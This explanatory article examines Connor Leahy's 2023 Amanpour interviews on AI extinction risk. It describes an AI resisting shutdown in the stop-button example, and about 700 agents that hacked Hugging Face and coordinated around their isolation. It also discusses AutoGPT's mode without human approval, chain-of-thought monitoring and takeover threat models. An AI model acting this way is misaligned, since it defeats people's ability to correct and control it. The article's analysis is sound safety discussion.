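# Connor Leahy's 2023 appearances on CNN's Amanpour

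## Who Connor Leahy was and how he came to be on the programme

On 2 May 2023 the broadcaster Christiane Amanpour interviewed Connor Leahy, then chief executive of the London AI company Conjecture, about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies much of today's AI, had just left Google and was warning the public about the technology. Amanpour quoted Hinton's view that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could lead to the extinction of the human race, and asked Leahy whether he agreed. Leahy went further, saying "I think it is quite likely unfortunately", though he gave no percentage. The exchange is in the transcript from PBS's *Amanpour and Company* (2023), which has "extension" of the human race where Amanpour plainly meant "extinction".

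The May interview was one segment of an hour-long programme. Leahy returned on 27 July 2023 for a longer panel discussion with three other guests who held different views.

### The terms

In this debate, extinction risk means the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. The people who worry about it mostly have in mind systems that do not exist yet. They use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for AI that can do the full range of human mental work, and superintelligence for AI that far exceeds humans at every kind of mental task.

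*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to extinction risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI progress does not stop at the human level, so superintelligence would probably follow quickly after AI that equals humans (AGI). It gives the example of the board game Go, where within about a year AI went from never beating even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. Go is a narrow task with a clear winner, so the example shows that machines can pass the human level fast, but it does not show whether they would do so in everything at once.

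On air Leahy spoke of "god-like" intelligence. When Amanpour asked what that meant, he described a system that surpasses humans at every type of reasoning and skill and, eventually, every physical task. Marietje Schaake, the next guest, objected to the word. According to the captions on the episode page of PBS's *Amanpour and Company* (2023), she said that these systems do not fall from the heavens and that people design, improve and test them day in and day out.

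Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. Amanpour called it "moral alignment", and took it to mean making sure that AI is "not bad and destructive". The word "moral" can mislead, because a perfectly obedient system would still do harm if its makers wanted harm. Much alignment research concerns the prior engineering question of whether anyone can get a very capable system to follow a chosen aim at all. Leahy described alignment in terms closer to control. He also distinguished it from AI safety, a somewhat larger field that includes other concerns.

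### From EleutherAI to Conjecture

Leahy is a German-American AI researcher. In 2019, at 24, he reverse-engineered GPT-2, according to Improve the News' profile *Connor Leahy*. GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next and can then write its own. OpenAI, which made GPT-2, had at first released only part of it.

The following year he co-founded EleutherAI, which began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord who wanted to build an open version of GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. Anyone can download, run and alter an open model, whereas OpenAI let outsiders use GPT-3 only through its own service. EleutherAI later released several models, including GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, along with the Pile, a large collection of text for training such systems. The speaker biography in Sifted's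 *Connor Leahy* calls him EleutherAI's former head and lists the group's interests as alignment, open-source research and scaling, the study of what happens as models grow.

This history is slightly at odds with one of his complaints in the May interview, that anyone with enough money and a big enough computer could do cutting-edge work and "release it on the internet and no one can stop them". EleutherAI had released models on the internet, but they were well behind the strongest of their day. Leahy objected to the race for superintelligence, and told Amanpour that many small applications of AI carried no significant risk.

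Conjecture grew out of EleutherAI. Leahy founded it with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, and most of the early staff had also come from the volunteer group. In its April 2022 launch announcement, Conjecture (2022) described itself as an alignment start-up. Its investors included Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, Patrick and John Collison. Venture capitalists invested about $10 million. The founders chose to run a for-profit company with products to sell because they thought this would let them raise money quickly and promise researchers several years of security. They kept complete control of the company.

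Conjecture planned to train and study advanced models "without pushing the capabilities frontier", that is, without making the most powerful AI more powerful. Much of this work was to be mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find out what the numbers inside a trained model do. One project was to locate and edit individual facts stored in a language model, and another was to train one model to label the parts of another in plain words. In its conceptual research, Conjecture proposed to treat models like GPT as simulators that produce many different characters and kinds of text, instead of the usual view of them as agents with a goal. It also planned to revisit older approaches to alignment, looking for ideas that researchers had dropped too soon.

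Two of the company's working assumptions help explain Leahy's tone on television. It expected AGI soon, and it thought the first AGI would probably come from existing machine-learning methods. Someone who holds both views will see a new chatbot as an early version of a dangerous AGI. The company also kept its results private by default because it feared some might help others build more dangerous systems.

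Leahy was only partly an outsider to the big laboratories. He did not work for Google or OpenAI, and his company was tiny beside them and had undertaken not to race them. But he ran a business that trained language models, with investors from the same technology world, and an alarming account of AI could be good publicity for a firm focused on making AI safe. Yet the remedies he asked for on air, including government control of AGI research, would have bound companies like his own. He included himself when he told Amanpour that the heads of such companies should not be the ones to decide.

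Viewers had little chance to weigh any of this. Amanpour introduced him as "an expert" and the head of an AI company. She asked what Conjecture did about the problem, but also asked about regulation, and Leahy answered the question about regulation. Shortly afterwards she said again that she wanted to know, but also asked about an international research laboratory, and he answered that question instead. He led Conjecture until 2026.

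### The programme and the news that spring

Amanpour, CNN's chief international anchor, presents the programme from London. A 2026 listing gives its CNN slot as 1 to 2 p.m. Eastern time, early evening in London. CNN broadcasts it as *Amanpour*, and American public television shows it as *Amanpour and Company*, a series that PBS and the New York station WNET launched with CNN in September 2018. It is a general current-affairs programme, and on 2 May Leahy and Schaake shared the hour with the cellist Yo-Yo Ma and Ben Smith, the founding editor of BuzzFeed News. Amanpour asked Leahy to explain the danger "in layman's terms".

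OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT the previous November, and AI had been in the news for months. Amanpour told viewers that, on the day of the interview, Samsung had banned its staff from using such tools and IBM had said it would pause hiring for jobs that AI might fill, which put nearly 8,000 jobs at risk over five years. The biggest story was Hinton's warning. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and journalists often called him the godfather of AI. CNN's *Isa Soares Tonight* (2023) also included his warning in its headlines that afternoon. Amanpour opened her own programme with a clip of him speaking to the BBC, and she first asked Leahy whether he shared Hinton's worries.

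Some experts disagreed. The Associated Press reported this the next day in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023), whose headline added that not everyone thought the situation so dire. None of those doubters was on Amanpour's programme. Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who worked on technology policy at Stanford University, disagreed with Leahy about how far existing law already covered AI, but she did not dispute the risk of extinction. She called it "preposterous" that anyone would go on playing with it.

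### Who signed the pause letter

Amanpour also brought up the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had published it in March 2023 to call for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Leahy said he wanted a longer pause.

Amanpour described the letter's signatories as "big A.I. and tech giants" and thought that Hinton "may have been one of them", but he had not signed it. A week later, her programme's correspondent Hari Sreenivasan interviewed Hinton and asked why he had not signed. "I thought it was completely unrealistic," Hinton replied, in the transcript from PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023). He said AI would be so useful in medicine, materials and weather forecasting that nobody was going to stop its development, but he allowed that the letter might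 have been a sensible way to get media attention.

Amanpour asked Leahy why the call "by the big giants of this" had gone nowhere, implying that the industry had tried to stop itself and failed. This description also needs correcting, because the letter was a request to the companies building the largest models and did not come from them. Sreenivasan named two famous technology figures, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, among its more than 1,000 signatories. Leahy did not correct Amanpour and answered that too many people were uninformed.

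### Hinton's own account

Sreenivasan's interview with Hinton aired on 9 May. It is a useful comparison with Leahy's because Leahy had appealed to Hinton's authority, calling him the closest thing the field had to Einstein.

Hinton explained that he had changed his mind only recently. For about fifty years he had assumed that computers would get better at learning as they became more like brains. Then a Google chatbot called PaLM explained why jokes were funny, which he had long used as a test of understanding. He was also struck that ChatGPT seemed to know thousands of times more than any one person, though its network had only about a trillion connections and a human brain has some 100 trillion. That suggested to him that ChatGPT had a better way of packing knowledge into its connections.

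Hinton's last reason was that artificial networks can be copied. A network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, which are numbers. Ten thousand copies of one model can therefore study different material and pool what they have learned by exchanging those numbers at trillions of bits a second. People have to use sentences, which carry perhaps hundreds of bits a second. Hinton's reasons support the view that machines may come to know and learn more than we do, but he was much less sure than Leahy that they would then take control. He thought it possible that humanity was a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence, and also thought it foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic.

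On 2 May, Leahy could fairly cite Hinton for the view that the danger was serious, but not for calling it "quite likely". Hinton's estimates later rose. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as saying in April 2024 that he put the existential threat at more than 50%.

The two men also differed on what should be done. Leahy wanted governments to step in. Hinton expected the companies' own researchers to work out how to keep control, through many small experiments along the way, and he wanted spending on safety raised from about 1% of the total to roughly half. He told Sreenivasan that Google had behaved responsibly and that he had left so that he could speak without having to think about its interests. He answered "Not much, really" when asked what he could say now that he could not have said a few months earlier.

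Even careful outlets had trouble distinguishing Hinton's warning from more familiar ones. In a report for NPR later that month, Allyn (2023) played a clip of Hinton saying that machines smarter than people might "get bad motives and take control", then told listeners that Hinton meant something more like disinformation campaigns that could interfere with elections. Hinton had told Sreenivasan that fake news was a real danger but "not the main thing" he was talking about.

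### The July panel and the repeats

Leahy appeared again on 27 July, when Christopher Nolan's film about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, was in cinemas. Two members of President Biden's cabinet had just published an article calling for quick, collective action on AI. Amanpour opened with the film and the article, according to the transcript from PBS's *Amanpour and Company* (2023). The other guests were Nina Schick, an adviser on AI who had written a book on deepfakes; Dame Wendy Hall, a professor of computer science; and Priya Lakhani, who ran the education company CENTURY Tech and had advised the British government. Amanpour reminded Leahy that they had spoken before and summed up his position for the others as the belief that machines could take over.

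Public television stations showed both programmes again. KCET's *Amanpour & Co* (2023), from Los Angeles, lists the May programme for 23 August 2023. Stations repeated the panel more often. GBH (2023), from Boston, lists it for November 2023 on a page headed 2020, and GPB's *Amanpour and Company* (2024), from Georgia, lists it for 30 August 2024.

It is doubtful that the panel was repeated again on 4 September 2023. The page for that date in PBS's *Amanpour and Company* (2023) has the panel's transcript under a description of an interview with Barack Obama, and the schedule in PBS SoCal's *Amanpour & Co* (2023) also lists the Obama interview. Most likely the Obama interview aired and PBS attached the wrong transcript.

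These repeats are poor evidence of public demand for Leahy's views, since several fall close to American holidays, when broadcasters often fill the schedule with old programmes. Nobody seems to have updated the panel either. When PBS's *Amanpour and Company* (2025) ran it on 2 January 2025, two months after the vote, Amanpour was still promising a discussion of misinformation "ahead of crucial US presidential elections".

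## The case Leahy made in the May interview

Leahy's argument on 2 May was roughly that the leading AI companies are trying to build systems that beat humans at everything. In his account, engineers grow these systems from data rather than writing them line by line, so nobody understands how they work inside or knows how to control them. If such a system were vastly more intelligent than the human race, Leahy did not expect it "to end well". Amanpour pressed him on the second point, and he explained it at some length, but he hardly explained why a system that nobody controls would harm people.

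### What the companies said they wanted

Leahy told Amanpour that Google, OpenAI and others were trying to build "god-like intelligence" and that their founding documents stated this aim explicitly. He was right about OpenAI's ambition. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", though it does not use the word "god-like". The charter is also not strictly a founding document, since OpenAI began in 2015 and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates the charter to 2018.

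"Most economically valuable work" is also a lower bar than Leahy's "every form of capability". OpenAI's mission page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, comes closer to his description with "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Three weeks after the interview, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) went beyond AGI. In it, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years.

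The investor Ian Hogarth had already used the phrase "god-like" in April, in a *Financial Times* essay summarised by Longreads in *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023). Hogarth warned of a force that could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race".

Leahy also said that heads of these laboratories had spoken publicly of extinction risk, some of them as early as 2011. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought, did so in written answers for a series of expert interviews, which *Interview Series On Risks From AI* dates to that year. He called AI his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of badly made AI causing human extinction within a year of human-level AI at maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and said that nobody had a good estimate.

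Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was blunter in 2015, before OpenAI existed. In a post reproduced in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts machine intelligence*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

### Grown, not written

Amanpour did not understand how people could build a machine without knowing how it worked. Leahy compared it to breeding bacteria. Someone who wants a bacterium that makes better milk, he said, does not need to know what all its genes do. They can try different bacteria, keep the ones that make good milk, breed those and repeat. He then asked her to imagine a box with billions of knobs and a supercomputer that turns them extremely fast until it finds a setting that works.

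The bacteria analogy illustrates well how someone can improve a thing by judging its results without knowing how it works, but it describes the training procedure less accurately. Breeding needs a population of competing bacteria that vary largely by chance. Language model developers normally train a single network and use calculus to work out how to change it.

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and the network, having processed the first five words, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The training program scores the error, called the loss, as the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 1.6. If the network had given "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.1. The program then calculates how the loss would change if each number in the network, called a weight, went up slightly. It moves every weight a small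 step in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight − (step size × rate at which the loss changes with that weight)

This is gradient descent, and the program repeats it over an enormous quantity of text. Leahy's knobs are almost literally the model's weights. The computer calculates which way to turn each one, though, whereas his word "twiddles" suggests that it turns them to see what happens. He also exaggerated the number of turns. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, but its training took roughly a hundred thousand rounds of adjustment, each of which changed all of them.

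Leahy's main point still holds after these corrections. Gradient descent produces a setting that works but no explanation of what any one knob does.

The word "grown" can make the process sound more natural than it is. People design the network, choose the text, write the training program and then train the model further on the kinds of answers they prefer. Schaake's objection to "god-like" applies here too, though Leahy warned Amanpour that the comparison with bacteria was not exact.

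### How much of the box is black

On air Leahy said that "we have no idea how these programs work internally" and called them "complete black boxes". On an Open Source Initiative podcast, apparently recorded in 2022, he had said nearly the opposite, calling the idea that neural networks are complete black boxes a "meme" that was "just false". He said he had found a great deal of structure inside them and was very optimistic that researchers would soon understand them far better. One of his examples was an experiment in which David Bau's laboratory edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. He added that nobody could yet see a fault in a model's behaviour, go inside and fix it.

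Spencer Greenberg challenged Leahy on the same point in June 2023, in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). Leahy conceded that "no idea" was "a bit of an exaggeration" and offered "basically no idea" instead. He then made a more careful claim, which is much easier to defend than what he said on Amanpour. He said he could not explain why GPT had given a particular answer, or predict from a model's numbers how it would behave in a situation it had not met.

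Researchers have since partly worked out how such models reach their answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, traced some of the internal steps in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers found that when the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it had candidate rhymes in place before it began the second line. When they suppressed the chosen word inside the network, the model wrote a line with a different ending. They also asked it how it had added 36 and 59. It described carrying the one, but internally one pathway had estimated the rough size of the sum while another had worked out the last digit. This is a clear example of what Leahy had told Greenberg, that a model's account of its own reasoning need not match what produced the answer.

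The team estimated that the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. So large models are not "complete black boxes", but nobody can yet inspect a large model's weights and certify that it is safe.

An easier approach is to read the reasoning that newer models write out before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several laboratories, argued that this gives developers a chance to catch a model planning something harmful. It called the opportunity fragile because future training could produce models whose written reasoning no longer reveals much. In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman still expected the emergent behaviours of AI to become "increasingly difficult to predict".

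### The step he left out

A system that nobody understands or controls will not necessarily hurt anyone. On air, Leahy said that vast intelligence would lead to a bad outcome but did not explain why. He explained it on both podcasts with a story about a robot.

Leahy gave the example of a very capable robot told to fetch coffee as fast as possible. It smashes through a wall and runs over the cat, and when its owner reaches for the off switch, it stops them. Leahy stressed that this requires no consciousness or will to live. The robot's program predicts that there will be coffee only if the owner doesn't press the switch, and a program that ranks outcomes only by coffee will therefore act to prevent the owner from pressing it.

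The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. More energy, money, computing power and knowledge make most goals easier to reach, and people who might interfere make them harder. Leahy's other example was a machine that likes building obelisks. It digs up mountains for stone, and people object. Because they have nuclear weapons, the machine removes them, much as dam builders drown an ant colony without hating ants.

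Leahy explained on the Open Source Initiative's podcast why it is hard to program the robot to accept being switched off. If fetching the coffee is worth 1 point and being switched off is worth 0, the robot will resist being switched off. If its designers raise the value of being switched off to 2, the robot will immediately press the button itself. If they try to make the two values exactly equal, a slight error in either direction will bring back one of these failures. Leahy called this the stop button problem and said that nobody knew how to solve it mathematically.

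By June 2023 he considered the robot the "old school" answer. His newer answer was that nobody would press the button anyway, because companies were building AI into everything they sold and hobbyists were running open models on their own machines.

Greenberg objected that an intelligent machine would know what its owner had meant. Leahy replied that knowing is not the same as caring. He said ChatGPT could describe its makers' intentions quite well, but a cleverly worded prompt could still get it to ignore them.

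Greenberg's harder objection was that a person who wants money does not usually want it enough to end all life on earth, so why would an AI? Leahy replied that people are lazy and, after trying for a while, settle for what they have. He expected AI systems to resemble speedrunners, hobbyists who spend years trying to finish a video game fractions of a second faster, because "that's how we build them".

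This is the weakest part of his case because it assumes much of what it needs to prove. Gradient descent pushes a network towards a better score during training, but the finished network won't necessarily pursue a goal of its own, let alone without limit. Conjecture's own view that models like GPT are simulators, not agents, also counts against his argument here.

Leahy's best answer was that people were already turning simulators into agents. A program called AutoGPT put GPT-4 in a loop. The model proposed a step, the program carried it out and returned the result, and the model proposed the next one. When Leahy asked AutoGPT for an impressive piece of science, it searched the web for promising fields, chose cancer research, saved a note to its memory and began looking for papers. By default he had to approve each command, but a continuous mode removed that check. The program's sample goal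 was to make as much money as possible. He told Greenberg that he expected systems of this type, though not AutoGPT itself, to end the world.

Leahy disliked giving detailed scenarios, because critics would refute one detail and think they had answered the whole argument. Greenberg offered him one in stages, asking whether a thousand copies of an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann could make a billion dollars, whether they could spend it on a hundred thousand more copies, and whether those could build an army of drones. Each stage sounds plausible, but the whole chain is less likely than any single stage. Someone who gives each of these three an 80% chance, and another 80% to the army defeating humanity, should put the whole chain at about 41%.

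Leahy would answer that there are many other routes. He compared the situation to playing the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, saying he could not predict the moves but could predict the winner. But chess has fixed rules, and Carlsen has a long record of winning.

### The people working on the problem

Leahy told Amanpour that probably fewer than 200 people worked full-time on alignment, "if I had to guess". The nearest careful estimate was about 400 people working directly on the danger of an AI catastrophe, with a 90% range of 200 to 1,000. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gave that figure in January 2023, in *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI?* About three quarters of those people did technical research. The estimate combined three counts, whose averages for technical work alone ranged from 196 to 580. Leahy's guess was low but not absurd, because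 alignment is only part of technical safety research.

McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted roughly 600 people in technical work and 500 in policy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Readers objected that this leaves out many university researchers and others outside dedicated safety organisations. Even if the true figure were several times larger, it would be small compared with the "tens of thousands" of engineers and scientists whom Leahy described as building more powerful systems.

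### What he wanted governments to do

Wanting a pause of more than six months was a change of mind for Leahy. On the earlier podcast he had called it "hopeless" to tell people not to develop AI, and had thought shutting it down was neither feasible nor desirable. By June 2023 he was telling Greenberg that slowing AI down was a tractable problem, and that he spent much of his time talking to policymakers, journalists and the public.

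As a first step, Leahy wanted Parliament and Congress to question the heads of the laboratories under oath about how risky they thought their work was. This proposal does not depend on the coffee robot example. He told Greenberg that if a company's leaders believe their product has a 10% or 20% chance of killing everyone and build it anyway, the rest of society has good reason to take away their keys, as it would with a drunk driver.

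Amanpour raised the idea of an international laboratory. She described CERN, the European centre for particle physics, as an intergovernmental body that did its research apart from the public until it had "developed the right things". Leahy said he would "absolutely love this" and wanted such a body to control AGI research in particular.

He then complained that there was "more regulation on selling a sandwich to the public" than on building a potentially god-like intelligence. He said there were no audits or licences. Schaake, speaking after him, did not accept that AI was "entirely a lawless space". She said discrimination is illegal whether a person or a program does it, but doubted that victims would find out, since only private companies could see how their systems worked. She added that the EU was in the final stages of agreeing its AI Act, which would set requirements according to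 risk for uses such as screening job applications and detecting fraud.

Schaake and Leahy were largely talking about different things, since her examples concerned what people do with AI and he was complaining that nobody supervised its creation. A law against discriminatory hiring does not stop a company from training a dangerous model it has not yet released. Schaake was no happier with the United States than Leahy was. The country had no federal data protection law, and few people she knew expected much from Congress.

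### What followed

Part of Leahy's wish came true two weeks later, though not because of him. On 16 May 2023, Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee under oath, as its witnesses customarily do. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he suggested that the government might require licences and tests for models above a certain level of capability.

Putting Altman under oath also achieved little at the hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman then said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" and that if the technology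 went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He did not mention extinction in that answer, and Blumenthal moved on.

Marcus proposed an organization like CERN devoted to AI safety. Altman preferred to cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself, an approach close to the one Schaake had described.

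Six days later, Altman and his colleagues developed the IAEA idea in *Governance of superintelligence*. To reduce existential risk, an international authority would inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. They also suggested that governments could merge the leading projects into one, or that developers could agree to limit how fast AI improved each year. This was surprisingly close to what Leahy had asked for, except that OpenAI intended to keep building. Its leaders argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

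The pause and the international laboratory remained proposals, and most of the laws that followed required companies to assess risks and disclose information. Before the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, legislators added rules requiring the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Act therefore partly addressed Leahy's concern as well as Schaake's. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law requires a company to get a licence before it trains a more powerful model.

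## Where the July panel disagreed, and the evidence since

Amanpour began the July panel by asking each guest what kept them up at night. Only Leahy named the loss of human control over machines. Nina Schick called an AI takeover hypothetical, and Wendy Hall worried that one small segment of society was designing the technology. Priya Lakhani's biggest fear was that people would fail to use AI for the good it could do.

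### What each guest argued

Leahy told Amanpour that he expected machines to take over by default, meaning if society did nothing to prevent it. In the PBS transcript, he compared this to what happened between humans and chimpanzees, which share an ancestor. Humans developed brains about three times as large, went to the moon and built nuclear weapons, and chimpanzees are now "at the complete mercy" of them. He thought humans could end up in the chimpanzees' position, but agreed with Schick that people could still choose a different path.

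Schick had advised political leaders before she turned to AI, and she saw it mainly as a question of power among people. "We decide," she said. She did not think current systems were sentient, and she thought it didn't matter whether they really understood anything, because they could already transform the labour market. She was concerned with who controlled them and to what ends. She said a few technology companies were already more powerful than most countries, and that AI would add to their power. Her argument holds even if AI never has aims of its own, because it concerns the aims of AI's owners.

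Hall thought the technology was less impressive than it looked. She called generative AI, which produces text and images, "actually very dumb", just natural language processing and predictive text. She saw "a lot of scaremongering" and suspected a bubble like the dot-com boom. She compared AI to the first cars, when someone had to walk in front with a lamp and nobody could have written sensible rules for the next hundred years of motoring. She therefore wanted fast action on immediate threats, above all fake material in the 2024 elections, and global rules that developed along with the technology. Putting immediate threats first is reasonable if the larger danger arrives slowly.

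Lakhani said that there was no AGI yet and that even the "godfathers" of AI agreed. But she also explained that people like Hinton were alarmed because newer systems carried their learning from one task to another and could copy it, while older ones did one task, such as playing chess. She wanted people to be excited about AI and "a bit terrified".

Her main concern was what people would lose by not using AI. Hospitals had too few radiologists to examine breast scans, she said, and Britain was short of 40,000 teachers. A tumour that nobody spots in time is as real a harm as anything AI might do. Her position conflicts with Leahy's less than it seems to, because a program that reads scans is one of the small applications he had told Amanpour he did not fear. The two positions would conflict if the best medical tools turned out to need the very powerful general systems he wanted to stop.

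### What they agreed on

All four thought people could still shape the outcome and that governments had to act. However, Schick stated "we decide" as fact, while Leahy treated it as something people had yet to do. Schick also worried about a few companies becoming dominant, which makes her phrase less reassuring, because "we" may then mean a handful of executives.

The others distrusted those companies too. Hall complained that "tech bros" dominated the advice that presidents and prime ministers heard, and Lakhani said it was a problem that power was centralised in four or five firms. Amanpour played a clip of Altman telling the Senate that AI could go "quite wrong". Leahy agreed with him, but advised viewers to watch "the hands, not the mouth" of chief executives.

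He gave Altman some credit, saying that no oil executive in the 1970s had asked governments for regulation because of climate change. But he wanted to know why Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind kept building what they warned about. He could only guess that they thought the danger was smaller or further off than he did.

Hall agreed that this was a good question, but she distrusted the companies for a different reason. Leahy thought their warnings were true and their conduct reckless, whereas Hall doubted the technology was as good as they claimed.

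### How capable the systems have become

Hall's "very dumb" is the easiest of these claims to test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, since agents are usually several times faster than people.

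GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's original chart showed that the length of task the best models could complete, called their time horizon, was doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In May 2026, METR added a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer, more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

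The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the exact figures. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put GPT-5's horizon anywhere between about 1 hour and 5 hours 15 minutes.

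Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI reported and 41 times those Google reported.

Mathematics is a more striking test. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns how far the spread of the prime numbers can stray from its expected pattern. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

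The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, two independent tools had confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several separate programs had accepted the logic. These programs reject a false step however plausible it sounds, so a system that only produced convincing text could not have passed.

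Alpöge contributed a great deal. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that Alpöge had guided Claude through months of repeated work. But he also wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett, 2026).

Written versions of the proof run to more than 250,000 pages, and nobody yet understands why it works. De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight they can share. This is a serious objection to treating the code as settling the matter, but it concerns what mathematicians have gained from the proof and does not support calling the system dumb.

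Hall's scepticism holds up better on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models' test designs have improved, though, going from "clearly below the bar" to borderline within a year.

One reason for the gap is that developers now train models with reinforcement learning as well as text prediction. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, and it works best where a computer can check the answer. So the evidence is now strongly against "very dumb" for mathematics and programming, but it doesn't show how far those gains will carry over to other work.

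Lakhani's statement that there was no AGI was fair in 2023, and the weakness in judgment suggests that public models still cannot do the full range of human mental work. Some forecasters expect that to change soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. It forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. A forecast is weaker evidence than a test result, but if this one is even roughly right, Hall's example of early motorists is a poor guide to how much time there is to write rules.

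### Testing the chimpanzee comparison

Leahy's comparison with chimpanzees is a good argument that a species can lose control of its future to a more capable one that bears it no ill will. Humans are not stronger than chimpanzees, and nobody set out to rule them. People cleared forests for farms and timber, and the chimpanzees could not stop them.

But brain size is only part of the explanation. People with brains as large as ours lived for perhaps 200,000 years before anyone built a rocket. Humans became powerful through language, cooperation in large groups, and knowledge that each generation added to. This probably helps Leahy's case, given Hinton's point that copies of an AI model can pool what they learn.

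The comparison is much less informative about motives. Humans evolved in competition for food and territory, so they want things that chimpanzees also need. AI systems have no such ancestry, so Leahy needs a separate argument, such as his story of the coffee robot, for why a more capable system would come into conflict with people.

Chimpanzees also did not design humans, whereas people choose what AI systems learn, test them and keep a switch to turn them off. This difference is the best support for Schick's "we decide", but its strength depends on how well those methods work. The chimpanzee comparison offers no evidence about whether developers can give a very capable system the aims they intend. It makes loss of control believable, but a single case from evolution cannot show that it is the default outcome.

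### What an agent incident shows about control

More direct evidence came in 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, over several days. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the hack for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned shared message board, pursuing goals that none of them could have achieved alone. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), there were roughly 700 agents, and they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

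This counts against the simplest reading of "we decide". The agents' isolation was a human decision, and it did not hold.

In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion article in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, Gebru and Bender argued that the real problem in that summer's hacking was poor security, and that talk of a "runaway model" lets a company shift responsibility onto its product. They are right that OpenAI was responsible for its agents, but a company can be at fault for weak security and also have agents that look for ways around it. If ordinary precautions would have stopped the agents, the incident is weaker evidence about what would happen in a well-defended system.

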